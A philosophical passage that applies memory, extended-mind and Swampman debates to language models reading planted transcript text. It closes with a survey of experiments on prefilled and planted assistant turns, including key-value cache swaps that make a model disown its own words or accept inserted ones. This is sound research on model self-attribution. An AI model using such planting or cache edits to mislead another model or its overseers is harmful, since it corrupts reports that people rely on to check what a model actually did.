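Version B fails even this weaker test, because the check never took place and so nobody was aware of it. Even if the experimenter had opened a real file and typed in what it said, version B would not clearly pass. Shoemaker notes that remembering firing a gun requires a different past experience from remembering hearing someone else fire one. Here the experimenter would have read a document on a screen, whereas the planted text describes an assistant receiving a tool result. In version C, the state could include a quasi-memory of 412 but not of 421,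 since nobody ever found a total of 421 in the file.

Shoemaker's discussion also bears on the word "I". If a man says from accurate memory that he saw John yesterday, he may be wrong that it was John, who might have a twin, but he can't be wrong in the same way about who did the seeing. Some first-person reports can be wrong about this. A man who remembers seeing a blushing face in a mirror may say "I blushed" when the face was his double's.

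The model's report that it checked the file resembles the mirror case. The transcript contains a request labelled as the assistant's, and the context state would be the same whether the model had written the request or only read it. The report can therefore be right that someone checked the file but wrong that the model did. Roache (2006) says in *A defence of quasi-memory* that a quasi-memory of doing something entitles a person to conclude only that somebody did it. A model seems able to conclude only this much from the assistant's turns, even when it wrote them.

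Some philosophers reject quasi-memory. Morgan thinks no one could stand in a memory-like relation to another person's past. Marya Schechtman argues that a memory's content depends partly on the rest of the person's psychology, so a transplanted memory would lose some of its content. *Further thoughts on memory*, a reply to Schechtman and other critics, holds instead that content depends on the subject's systematic relations to the physical and social environment. When one model takes over a conversation from another, it receives only the tokens, and its weights compute different activations from them. If Schechtman is right, some content could be lost even though the text is unchanged.

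### Dropping the causal link

Kourken Michaelian's simulation theory removes the causal condition. Studies suggest that the same system in the brain reconstructs past events and imagines future ones, and Michaelian concludes that to remember is to imagine the past. In Langland-Hassan's summary, a person successfully remembers when a reliable "episodic construction system" produces an accurate representation of an event from that person's past. None of the information has to come from the original experience.

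B still fails here because its representation is inaccurate. In C, 412 could be a successful memory, unlike 421. Suppose the model did open the file last week, in a conversation that someone has since deleted, and an experimenter who doesn't know this happens to type the same exchange. The planted account is accurate and concerns something the model did, but it has no causal connection to that event.

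On the causal theory, this case is the same as Roger's lucky story. The simulation theory has no single answer. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, classifies memory errors by whether the representation is accurate, whether the process is reliable, and whether the process is internal to the person remembering. Here the experimenter supplied all the information, so the process isn't internal. But Langland-Hassan reports that Michaelian now thinks relearning and remembering should not be distinguished. If so, the outside source would not disqualify the planted account as memory, though its accuracy would still be due more to luck than to a reliable process.

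The theory may also exclude version A. In *Naturalism and Simulationism in the Philosophy of Memory*, Andonovski and Michaelian describe remembering as the work of a specialised brain system. A language model uses the same machinery for continuing its own conversations, summarising contracts and writing fiction. The theory may require a system that specialises in reconstructing events, and nobody has shown that a model has one.

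### Otto's notebook

Records can be used for more than remembering events. In *The extended mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argue that a notebook can also hold ordinary beliefs. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked up the address, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga.

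Clark and Chalmers list four features that make this description fit. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information, and he automatically endorses what he finds. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is there.

A transcript has the first two features to a greater degree than Otto's notebook, because the model has it available for every word it produces in the conversation. It is less clear whether models automatically endorse what the transcript contains, since Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models often abandon a planted claim when challenged. But this applies to both A and B.

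Only past endorsement could distinguish the three cases. In A, the model produced the sentence itself, which is at least something like endorsing it, though calling this conscious would be a stretch. In B, the model never endorsed the sentence before reading it in the transcript. In C, it endorsed 412, and someone replaced that with 421.

Clark and Chalmers doubt that belief requires past endorsement. They suggest that a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever endorsing them. In a footnote, they recognise that requiring past endorsement would make history part of what makes something a belief. They say one could either remove history from the account or keep it and rely mostly on present features.

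Clark and Chalmers also ask whether Otto believes the new information if someone tampers with his notebook, but they give no general answer. If a stranger forges an entry that puts the museum on 51st Street, Otto will walk there. Clark and Chalmers think that a Twin Otto who wrote down the same wrong address by mistake believes the museum is on 51st Street. If belief doesn't require that Otto endorsed the entry in the past, then he believes the forged address too. By the same reasoning, an entry that an experimenter writes in a transcript could be the model's belief.

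Keeping the condition would affect only what Otto believes while the notebook is closed. Once he reads the forged entry and accepts it, he believes it in the ordinary way, whoever wrote it. For a model, the condition could at most rule out planted text as a belief while it is stored on a server between messages. Once the model has processed the text, the question is again what the resulting state does.

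### Luck, testimony and knowledge

Memory normally preserves knowledge that came from somewhere else, as Hoerl explains in a companion entry to *Causal Theories of Memory*. If the model in A knew the total when it received the tool result, it can still know the total several turns later. The model in B never had any knowledge to preserve.

A planted sentence could still be true. If the experimenter types 412 at random and the user's file happens to contain that total, the model is right only by luck. If the experimenter copies the total from the file, the model may know it by testimony, or taking someone's word for it. Langland-Hassan mentions a patient who can picture his own heart surgery only because the surgeon described it. The patient doesn't remember the operation, but he can know a good deal about it.

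The planted sentence is testimony, but the model has no sign that anyone else is speaking, and the sentence says the assistant did the check. Kent's case suggests that the model could still have knowledge despite mistaking its source. In Langland-Hassan's version, Kent later forgets that Gray told him about the accident and thinks he remembers it. He is wrong about how he knows, but it would be harsh to say that he no longer knows the accident happened. The model might similarly know the total while being wrong that it checked the file.

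One reason to be stricter about the model is that Kent could decide whether to trust Gray, while the model can't judge the honesty of someone it has no reason to suspect is there. The model would have accepted 397 if the experimenter had typed that instead, so a lot depends on who does the typing. A developer who inserts only verified figures is a reliable source, but a researcher who picks figures to suit an experiment is not, and may not be testifying at all, like an actor saying a line.

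A model can rely on planted text without being at fault. Hoerl describes the view that memory matters because it frees people from having to justify the same beliefs repeatedly. A long inquiry would stall if each step required checking all the earlier ones, and an assistant would never finish its task if it reopened the file before every sentence. On this view, the model in B reasonably relies on the assistant's earlier turn, although what it believes is false. The model in C has less excuse, because it could check against the correct figure, which is still in the transcript.

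### Is "memory" only a label?

A functionalist can accept nearly all of this and reply that none of it concerns what kind of state the model is in. A watch is called an heirloom because of how its owner came to have it, but it keeps time just as an identical watch from a shop would. "Memory" may likewise be a label for states with a certain past. Shoemaker raises this possibility when he asks whether people merely refuse to call something remembering if the person wasn't present at the event. If so, A's state may deserve the label and B's may not, but the two states are otherwise the same.

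Some functionalists would call both states memory. Fernández argues in *The Metaphysics of Memory* that a mental state counts as remembering if it has the right functional role. As Michaelian and Robins explain the proposal, states with this role tend to come from past experience and to cause beliefs, but a particular state can qualify even if no such experience caused it. Fernández also allows that people can remember things that didn't happen. The state in B could then be a case of remembering, though an unsuccessful one.

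Causes can still matter on this view. *Causation in Memory* distinguishes the claim that each individual memory needs the right cause from the claim that causation explains why memory in general is reliable. A functionalist can reject the first claim and keep the second. Sentences like "I checked the file" are usually reliable because most of them follow a real check, even though the one in B does not.

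The functionalist's reply works well for predicting what the model will do next, but it is less helpful to a user deciding whether to pay $412. If the user learns that an experimenter typed the sentence, it makes sense to look for the file, even though nothing inside the model has changed.

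## Swampman is imaginary, planted transcripts are real: does the standard defence survive?

According to teleosemantics, Swampman has no beliefs, desires or plans when he first walks out of the swamp, because neither selection nor learning has shaped anything in him. Most people find this hard to accept, and many critics treat it as a reason to reject the theory. Its supporters usually reply that Swampman is imaginary, while their theory is about real minds. Planted transcripts challenge this reply because they are real, and each one gives a model a state with an unusual past.

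### The case for Swampman's thoughts

The simplest reason to think that Swampman has thoughts is that he does everything a thinker does. The objection becomes stronger when we ask how to treat him. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), Papineau recalls that a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill swamp people and eat them. Papineau first answered that swamp people might be conscious even without beliefs, which would make it wrong. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing a person seems worse because people have plans and relationships, and a creature that represents nothing can't have those.

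David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagined a medical version. A patient who can no longer form certain beliefs is due to receive a silicon implant that will restore them. Stray molecules happen to form a perfect copy of the implant, and the surgeon uses the copy by mistake. The patient recovers fully. It would be absurd for the patient to complain that the implant had no history, which suggests that history isn't what people care about in a belief.

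### The comparison with water

Millikan, Neander and Papineau reply that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation is, not of what people mean by the word. People recognised water by its look and taste for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it consists of H₂O. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters think that being able to recognise thoughts in everyday life likewise doesn't make us experts on their nature.

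Putnam imagined a distant planet where the water-like liquid has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Nobody thinks his story refutes chemistry, because XYZ would just be a different liquid that people could mistake for water. In the same way, Swampman could have states that people would mistake for beliefs.

Millikan adds that scientists need categories whose members resemble one another for a reason. Studying one tiger tells a biologist about others because their common ancestry makes them alike. Swampman resembles human beings only by coincidence, so he isn't a member of the group that psychologists study. Neander concludes that we should judge a theory of content by how well it handles people and other existing creatures.

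Papineau also answered Sundt-Ohlsen by distinguishing the role that beliefs play from the states that play it. In the actual world, he argued, the states that play the role all have a selection history. In a world with swamp people, other states would play it, and we would rightly care about those. A traveller dying of thirst would drink from a pool of XYZ, but this wouldn't show that water isn't H₂O.

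In 2001 Papineau left open whether Swampman has beliefs. He has none if "belief" always refers to the kind of state that plays the belief role in our world, but plenty if it refers to whatever plays that role in the situation under discussion. By 2022 Papineau had given up this neutrality and wrote that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

Papineau himself says that the defence works only if real exceptions are rare. A few would do little harm, just as chemists can make allowances for rare molecules of heavy water if this keeps their theory simple. But if there were many real swamp people, the states that play the role of belief wouldn't share a selection history, and teleosemantics would be false. So it matters how many real things behave as if they had beliefs but lack the right history.

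### Is a history anything like H₂O?

Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the comparison with water fails even if Swampman stays imaginary. As Papineau reports the objection, a description can fit something without revealing its nature. Water is the liquid that covers 71% of the Earth's surface, but being H₂O is what makes it water, because that explains how it behaves. A selection history doesn't seem to explain what a belief does now. Swampman's states would cause the same behaviour as Davidson's, so the explanation should lie in something the two men share, such as the structure of their brains.

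As a repair, Schulte suggested that the everyday idea of a belief might include a standard, so that someone who believes something false has fallen short. A selection history could explain this standard, as it explains why a heart that can't pump is defective. Papineau doubts that this helps. If the standard is meant to give people a reason to believe what is true, selection can't supply that reason, since evolution may have shaped our knuckles for hitting people without giving us any reason to hit them. If the standard only sorts beliefs into correct and incorrect, theories that don't appeal to history can do that too.

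Kim argued in 2021 that a merely possible case can refute teleosemantics. If a selection history is part of what makes something a belief, nothing could be a belief without one, so a single possible believer with no selection history would be a counterexample. Chemists can exclude XYZ because they classify substances partly by their composition. Teleosemanticists need a similar reason to exclude a belief with no selection history, and Kim concludes that they have to address the intuition that Swampman has beliefs directly.

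In his 2022 paper, Papineau answers Schulte by changing what a theory of a thing's nature has to explain. He thinks it must explain why the many features shared by members of a natural kind occur together. All samples of water have the same density, boiling point and electrical conductivity, and their composition explains why. Sometimes the explanation is historical. Every copy of *Moby Dick* contains the same words because publishers copied them from one original. Swallows, bats and dragonflies are not close relatives, but those that hunt insects in flight all have sharp senses and can swoop, because selection favoured these traits in each group.

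He thinks representation resembles this last example. Eyes alone have evolved separately dozens of times, yet animals that represent their surroundings have a lot in common:

- Their inner states fit their behaviour to things at a distance.
- They have a range of such states for a range of circumstances.
- They can recognise the same thing under different conditions, as a monkey recognises a leopard from different angles.
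- They build complex representations out of simpler ones, such as edges.
- They adjust their responses through learning.

Similar selection pressures explain why these features keep appearing together, so Papineau identifies representation with having that sort of history.

This reply answers Schulte's complaint that history explains nothing, but it is less convincing as an account of what representation is. By the same reasoning, Papineau holds that something is an aerial insectivore only if selection shaped it to catch insects in flight. A bird that lightning assembled yesterday would therefore not be one, however many insects it caught in flight. Most people would probably say that catching them is enough. Kim (2023), in *Necessity, Essence, and Explanation*, also criticises the general account of natural kinds behind this reply, which Papineau developed with Marion Godman and Antonella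 Mallozzi, and finds their arguments fallacious.

### Swampman as a test of explanations

In 2025, Richmond proposed using Swampman in a way that avoids the dispute about whether he has beliefs. Richmond agrees with Millikan that Swampman is too strange to serve as an example of a creature that represents, but thinks Swampman can still help show which facts a scientific explanation depends on.

Richmond compares this to correcting a physics student who thinks quantum mechanics requires conscious observers. A teacher could ask the student to imagine a universe with no minds, in which a physics laboratory pops into existence and an experiment runs. The usual explanation of the results would still work, so it can't depend on consciousness. Biologists reason similarly about real animals. Toads will hunt small pieces of moving cardboard, and nobody objects that the cardboard isn't a real worm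 when biologists conclude that hunting doesn't depend on most of the features that distinguish the two.

Richmond imagines giving Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling either which man it has. Researchers in both try to explain how their subject remembers things and finds his way around. They would run the same tests, build the same models and make equally good predictions. So explanations of this sort, which refer to representations, don't depend on a selection history. If scientists should define representation by its role in their explanations, they should leave history out of the definition.

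Pointing out that Swampman is imaginary doesn't answer this. A teleosemanticist has to name something that the laboratory with Davidson could explain and the other couldn't. Papineau offers a possible candidate. If someone uses an old bicycle as a spinning wheel, knowing that it began as a bicycle would help to explain its quirks, and knowing what evolution shaped a brain to do might help in the same way. But scientists who wrongly assumed that Swampman had evolved would predict his quirks just as well, because he has the same ones as Davidson. History does explain why similar abilities appear in so many species, but Richmond's argument isn't about that.

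*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) describes a problem for theories of content that leave out history. Some of these theories base a state's content on what the system is now disposed to do, such as correcting the state when it doesn't match the world. A person in a blindfold can't correct a visual state, so the state seems to lose its content. The theorist can reply that only behaviour under standard conditions counts, but Hundertmark argues that design and selection are what plausibly determine those conditions, so the reply depends on history. The same problem would arise for a language model. If its state is about a file's total only because the model would correct it after rereading the file, the state would lose its content whenever the file server went down.

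### Organisms that did or could exist

Other critics accept the challenge to find real cases. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, looks for them in the evolutionary past. Since animals now have representations and their distant ancestors had none, some creature must have been the first to have one. Suppose a mutation gave this creature an inner state that occurred when a certain danger was near and made it move away. It survived and passed the state on to its offspring, which behaved just as it did. According to teleosemantics, the offspring's states could represent the danger because selection had already favoured such states, but the parent's state represented nothing.

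Unlike Swampman, the first creature to have a representation had ancestors and wasn't a copy of anything. But its new state had no selection history, which is the feature that matters. The argument works even if the first representation was only slightly different from what came before, so the fact that evolution is gradual doesn't answer it. Peters adds that every type of representation had a first owner, so there have been many such creatures.

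For later types, a teleosemanticist can often reply that the new state derived its function from an older mechanism, as the chameleon's new skin pattern did, but the first representation had no older mechanism behind it. Even so, these creatures don't clearly meet Papineau's condition. Each was a single animal, perhaps with billions of descendants, so the group is more like rare molecules of heavy water than lakes full of XYZ. It is also much easier to accept that a simple animal's first useful twitch represented nothing than to accept the same of a man who seems to be discussing philosophy.

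Peters thinks the problem is worse for philosophers such as Dretske, who combine teleosemantics with the view that conscious experience consists in representing things. They have to say that the first creature was unconscious and its offspring were conscious, although both behaved identically. Consciousness would then seem to make no difference to what animals do.

Sebastián (2016), in *Functions and mental representation*, describes a creature that genetic engineers could try to make. A computer generates a random sequence of DNA bases, a machine builds the DNA, and a technician puts it into a cell that can grow into a complete organism. Nearly every attempt would produce nothing that could live, but one might produce a human baby, whom Sebastián calls Randoman.

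The chance of getting any particular sequence of n bases at random is (1/4)ⁿ, and a human genome has about three billion bases. Many different sequences would produce a human being, but even together they are a tiny share of the possibilities. Sebastián thinks this doesn't matter, because what we should say about someone's mind doesn't depend on how unlikely their birth was. That seems right, but Papineau's condition requires many actual cases, and Randoman shows only that no law of nature rules out a creature like Swampman.

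A stronger part of the argument doesn't depend on how likely Randoman is. Suppose he grows up, goes into a shop for what look like strawberries, finds that they are raspberries and leaves with peaches. He explains that he wanted strawberries and made a mistake. If psychologists could explain this without saying that he represented anything, they could explain our shopping trips that way too. If they do need representations, then states with no evolutionary history can serve as representations. We have states that play the same role, so their evolutionary history seems to add nothing to the explanation.

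Sebastián directs this at theories that require natural selection. Randoman has had a childhood in which to learn, so a theory that accepts learning as a source of content could allow that he thought about strawberries. This matters for language models, which have had a lot of training but no evolution of their own.

### Which machines are swamp creatures?

Planted transcripts easily meet the requirement to be real and common. But they are poor swamp cases, because only the text has an unusual history. The model in version B of the file-total case has the same training as the model in version A.

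Richmond's blind trial would be easy to run on these two versions. One team could receive the context state from A and another the state from B, without being told which was which. Both would find the same mechanism carrying 412 to the model's answer. This would show that explaining how the model uses the figure doesn't require knowing whether there was a file. Because both models were trained, it wouldn't show whether the explanation depends on training. Testing that would require a machine whose own organisation had a different origin, and several kinds of machine come closer to this than B does.

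| Machine | Origin of its organisation | Selection history | Does it behave as if it had representations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model reading a planted transcript | Training | Yes | Yes |
| Copy of a trained model | Copying | Yes, inherited | Yes |
| Network with hand-written weights | A programmer's plan | Only through the programmer | Perhaps, on a narrow task |
| Untrained network with random weights | Chance | No | No |
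| Trained model with random activations that happen to match a normal state | Training, except for the inserted state | Yes for the model, no for the inserted state | Yes |
| Network whose random weights happen to match trained ones | Chance | No | Yes |

Copied weights are the most common case, since companies run many copies of a model and only the original went through training. Millikan's rules settle this case. As Sebastián explains her view, things belong to one type, and share its functions, when they are alike because of copying. If engineers built a man from a map of Davidson's DNA, his states could inherit functions from Davidson's. A painter who followed a list of every brushstroke in Picasso's *Guernica* would also make a copy, but spilled paint that happened to look the same would not be one. By this rule, every copy of a model's weights has the history of the original, whether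 someone downloaded the weights or typed them in by hand from a printout.

When a programmer works out the weights of a small network instead of training it, the network's organisation is neither copied nor accidental. Its functions come from the programmer's purposes, just as a computer's fan has the function of cooling because someone put it there to cool. The weights are like the engineer-designed silicon implant that Papineau discusses. He notes that teleosemanticists could give that implant a history of a sort, because it came from a technician's beliefs and desires, which have selection histories themselves. That is why Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson needed an implant that formed by chance.

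Networks with random weights are closer to Swampman, since they have no selection history. They are also very common, because training normally begins with one. But they produce gibberish, so nobody is tempted to say that they have beliefs, and they don't threaten teleosemantics.

Suppose a researcher fills part of a trained model's cache with random numbers that happen to match those the model would have computed from "the total is 412". This is like the chance-built implant, because a part with no history works perfectly inside a system that has a history. By Millikan's copying rule, the random numbers don't inherit a function, unlike numbers copied from an earlier run. They might still have content under a theory on which content depends only on the mechanism that uses the state. In practice an exact match won't happen, because the numbers for a single token take up about 2.6 million bits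 in a typical large model.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a machine Swampman, whose weights would completely match a trained model's, but it is as imaginary as the original. So the machines that exist in large numbers either have a selection history or don't behave as if they had beliefs. The standard defence therefore survives planted transcripts, provided that training counts as a kind of selection.

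That proviso matters because, if only natural selection counts, ordinary language models are a problem for the theory, whoever wrote their transcripts. They are real and numerous, and their states do at least some of what beliefs do. Landau and Keren warn that a theory which bases content solely on evolution will struggle to account for them. In his 2022 paper, Papineau says that a representational system is one that natural selection has shaped to help animals fit their behaviour to their circumstances. Taken literally, this excludes every language model. But he also allows for selection among neural connections within a lifetime, and training is much more like that than like the lightning strike that created Swampman. A defender therefore has to count training as selection or argue that language models' states don't really do what beliefs do. Otherwise, by Papineau's own condition, language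 models count against the theory.

Planted transcripts are a bigger problem for a different claim, that a belief about something requires causal contact with it. It is now easy to produce real states that act like beliefs about a file when no such file exists. Similar states were never rare in people either, since many children believe that Father Christmas is coming. These cases make the claim harder to defend in the same way, by saying that contact is the hidden nature of belief. Contact might still be necessary for a belief about one particular file.

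### Could content arrive during a conversation?

Some philosophers accept that Swampman starts with no content but think he soon gets some. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, agrees with Millikan that content needs a standard of correct functioning, and that Swampman has none when he first appears. If he appeared as an exact copy of a man having a heart attack, nothing would be wrong with his heart, because it wouldn't yet be supposed to do anything. But Lalor thinks such a standard can come from any suitable causal reason why a structure continues to be there, and that natural selection is only one such reason.

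Suppose Swampman appears with his hand already moving to wave away a fly. If there is no fly, he will soon stop. If there is one, he will follow it with his eyes and keep waving. The fly's movements then provide feedback that sustains the states controlling his hand, and Lalor thinks those states are now about the fly. He compares this to riding a bicycle at the first attempt, where the rider has learned very quickly but is really riding.

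Lalor's Swampman acquires content gradually. Looking at a tree can give him states about edges, but not thoughts about a politician he has never heard of. He can begin to have thoughts about beeches once he asks for directions to one and somebody answers. If something moved him from planet to planet before he could finish looking at anything, he would have no content.

Shea's version of teleosemantics also lets Swampman acquire content through experience, though perhaps less quickly, since Landau and Keren say it requires stable patterns of success and failure. Millikan and Neander are stricter because they think learning itself depends on abilities that evolution has shaped, so Swampman could only appear to learn. Lalor replies that this favours evolution over other causes for no good reason.

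None of these philosophers discusses a model whose weights stay fixed during a conversation, but their accounts can be applied to one. Suppose a company starts using the network whose random weights happen to match trained ones, and never trains it. Success can strengthen the connections in Swampman's brain that produced it, but the network's weights stay the same whether it answers well or badly, so nothing in the conversation explains why they are still there. The cache doesn't select anything by itself either, because the program normally keeps entries for failed attempts along with those for successful ones.

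However, feedback can change which entries the model uses. Suppose the model adds up the wrong column of a spreadsheet, and an accounting program rejects the total. The model tries another column, the program accepts the result, and the model uses that column for the next ten spreadsheets. It now has a stable method, which it keeps because the method worked. This comes close to what Shea and Lalor require, although no weight has changed. The new content would be about the spreadsheets, and it would disappear with the transcript.

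A short exchange like version B includes no such feedback. The user asks for the total, the model answers 412, and nothing afterwards shows whether the answer was right. An experimenter could add a line in which the accounting program accepts the figure, but the model would then repeat 412 because somebody typed that line. No actual success would explain why the state continued to guide its answers. Genuine feedback could begin later if the network tried to pay a real invoice and the payment was rejected.

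Fixed weights can also meet Lalor's condition more slowly. The company might try several networks and keep this one because its customers get correct totals. The weights would then still be in use because of what they do, even though no conversation had altered them. This selection between models could give the network's file-reading mechanism a function that lasted beyond one transcript.

Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* drops the special role of biology. In this version, a thing's meaning is what an optimisation process has made it reflect. A training algorithm optimised the language model, people optimised the algorithm, and evolution optimised people, but the theory doesn't require the chain to end in evolution. Training therefore counts as a source of meaning without any special argument, which removes the difficulty that ordinary language models raise for Papineau.

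Demski considers two ways to understand optimisation. On the first, it is a process that actually took place. Swampman's first thoughts would then mean nothing, but his brain would begin to optimise them as he looked around. On the second, it depends on how a thing is organised now, and a state counts as optimised if we can predict it well by assuming that it serves a purpose. A chess grandmaster's moves are easy to explain by the desire to win, and Swampman's thoughts would be easy to explain as attempts to match the world. On the second reading, he has meaningful thoughts immediately, and so does the network with lucky weights.

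The second reading has an awkward consequence, which Demski accepts. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas may briefly form the shape "1+1=2", and this would mean something although nobody wrote it. James Diacoumis, whose comments prompted Demski's discussion, suggests avoiding this by requiring a system with parts that produce and use the state, whatever their history. A cloud of gas has no such parts. This requirement would probably give content to random numbers in a language model's working cache that happened to match a normal state, but not to the same numbers on a disk that no model ever read.

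## Experiments on whether models recognise planted text

Several groups of researchers have tested whether models can notice planted text. But when planted text matches word for word what the model would have written, as in version B of the file-total case, the context state is the same as if the model had written it. Researchers then can't determine from that state who wrote the text, whether they ask the model, train a probe on its activations, or use some better technique.

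### What a model could go on

Most planted text isn't such a good match, and then the words themselves are evidence. Let t be the text in the assistant's turn and c the conversation before it. By Bayes' rule,

odds(planted | t, c) = odds(planted | c) × P(t | c, planted) / P(t | c, model)

Suppose an experimenter plants half of the replies in a test, so the odds start out even, and always plants the answer "blockbuster games". If the model would give that answer one time in a hundred, seeing it raises the odds that it was planted to 100 to 1. But if the experimenter imitates the model so well that both are equally likely to give any particular reply, the odds stay even and the text is no evidence of who wrote it.

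A model can therefore recognise planted text only through a mismatch with what it tends to write, which could be in style, preference or a plan it had formed. This method can fail, because sampling sometimes produces an unlikely answer without any tampering. In version C, a model could detect that 421 differs from the tool's 412, but it couldn't tell whether the cause was tampering or its own copying error.

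### Confidence when reading its own text

A model might react to its own text without saying anything about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a reaction in how sure models are of the next token. They measured entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. An even choice between two tokens gives about 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

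Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. Web pages differ from chat replies in many ways, so Asvin G. and Lindsey also had five models from different developers answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all the answers in the assistant's turn, and every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. Predictable prose from Llama would not explain this, because the other four models would then have had their lowest average entropy on Llama's answers too.

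The effect grew with model size. It was essentially absent at about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. It also depended on training. The developers of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion weights, have released copies from several stages of its training. The copy trained only to predict text showed no effect. After training on example replies, the model was more confident on its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. Preference tuning extended the effect to text in the user's turn and text with no labels, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks made it larger. The effect's appearance before reinforcement learning is surprising because in both of those earlier stages, training on example replies and preference tuning, the model learned from replies supplied to it, not from replies it was producing as it trained.

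Part of the explanation is surprise. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model had given it. Asvin G. and Lindsey added a single token to a fixed text, choosing a likely token on some trials and an unlikely one on others, and measured the entropy of the next prediction, H′. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

The positive slope, a, means that a token more surprising than expected makes the model less sure of what comes next. In chats, β was strongly negative, so the model became more confident even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Outside chats, β was close to zero. When the researchers pushed the model's activations in the direction associated with high surprise, entropy rose, which shows that this internal signal causally affects confidence.

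A model can become more confident after unsurprising text without representing that it wrote the text. Another result was that Llama was less confident when it was playing a scientist and read text it had written as a pirate, even though the same weights had produced that text. This suggests that confidence depends on how close the text comes to what the model would write in its present role, rather than on authorship itself.

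### Checking the answer against a plan

Asvin G. and Lindsey also studied mismatches between text and a model's plan. They gave Llama open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. The chat model chose the same few topics repeatedly, while the topics from the version trained only on text prediction varied much more. So the chat model had largely settled on a topic before writing its first word.

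The researchers then started the reply with a few words about a particular topic, such as "Haggis is", which Llama had written itself when asked to describe haggis. After the open request, these words usually depart from what the model was about to say. For all eight topics, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open request than after the specific one. The text-prediction model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because naming a food narrows an otherwise open question.

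In the next experiment, the researchers told Llama there was a 50% chance that someone had written the start of its reply. They asked it to answer the question, examine its answer and say explicitly whether that answer had been prefilled. Then they replaced the key-value cache entries for the user's words with entries computed from a different request, and left the assistant's answer unchanged.

In one direction, Llama freely chose a food and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then swapped in the entries for "Describe haggis", so that the stored request no longer matched the answer. Llama then reported that someone had prefilled words it had just written. This worked for all 8 topics at some point in the reply, but for only 5 when the swap took effect from the first word.

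In the other direction, the researchers prefilled "Haggis is" after the open request, and Llama correctly flagged the prefill. They then swapped in the entries for the request about haggis. They tested the five topics in which Llama reliably noticed short prefills, and the verdict flipped in all five. Before the swap, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements.

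These results don't break the logical limit, because the edited cache is no longer the one that the tokens would produce. They show that Llama's verdict depends on comparing the answer with what the cache entries for the user's words imply it would have said. Editing those entries can therefore make Llama disown its own words or accept someone else's. Swapping them worked even after the answer was complete, just before Llama began to examine it, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it needs to give a verdict.

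Llama's explanations don't mention any of this. In one sample reply about a colour, it correctly reported a prefill and said that its first sentence seemed more poetic than its usual tone. The instructions had suggested looking for changes of style. But the cache swap reverses verdicts without changing the answer's wording, so the verdicts can't depend on style alone.

The explicit verdict also doesn't come from the surprise signal. The researchers split the swap's effect into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy and a remainder. The surprise part alone left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. A model may therefore react to foreign text without being able to report it. This could help explain why *Know Thyself?* (2025) found models close to chance at naming which of ten models had written a text, even though each model in the entropy experiment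 responded differently to its own writing. The cache experiment used very simple requests and tested only Llama, which is well behind current models.

### Noticing a plant and resisting it

Wang and colleagues studied newer models and distinguished detection, in which a model says that text wasn't its own, from resistance, in which it drifts back to what it would have said on its own. They began with 1,527 questions about trivial preferences and, for each model, kept only those it answered the same way in seven wordings. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 652.

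The researchers planted text supporting the opposite choice in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in a complete earlier turn. Another model judged which choice the reply finally supported. The researchers then asked the tested model whether all of its earlier text was its own, and it had to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

In the main experiment, the tested model had written the planted text itself, in a separate conversation where it was told to argue for the other option. So a correct "not me" doesn't mean that the model had spotted another writer, since the same weights had produced the text in a different conversation.

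| Claude Opus 4.5 | Planted reasoning | Planted start of answer | Planted earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected the plant | 34% | 35% | 9% |
| Detected it but went along with it | 11% | 28% | 4% |
| Resisted it without detecting it | 25% | 12% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never denied writing text that it had written in the conversation, so a denial was strong evidence that the text was planted. A claim to have written the text was only weak evidence that it was not planted.

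Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08) across all the models and conditions. Opus 4.5 sometimes recognised a planted opening and continued with it anyway, and sometimes returned to its own preference but then said that it had written everything. In one case the planted answer was a manicured lawn, although Opus 4.5 preferred wildflower gardens. The model switched to wildflowers and explained that its first answer had leaned toward what people conventionally value, but it didn't detect that the answer had been planted.

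Detection and resistance also have different causes. Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the planted text without changing its position. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and by almost 23 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Rephrasing had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the planted text opposed the model's usual choice. That is partly built into the measure, because a model that returns to its usual answer counts as resisting only if the planted text argued for the other one. But resistance also rose with the consistency of the model's original preference, while detection stayed flat.

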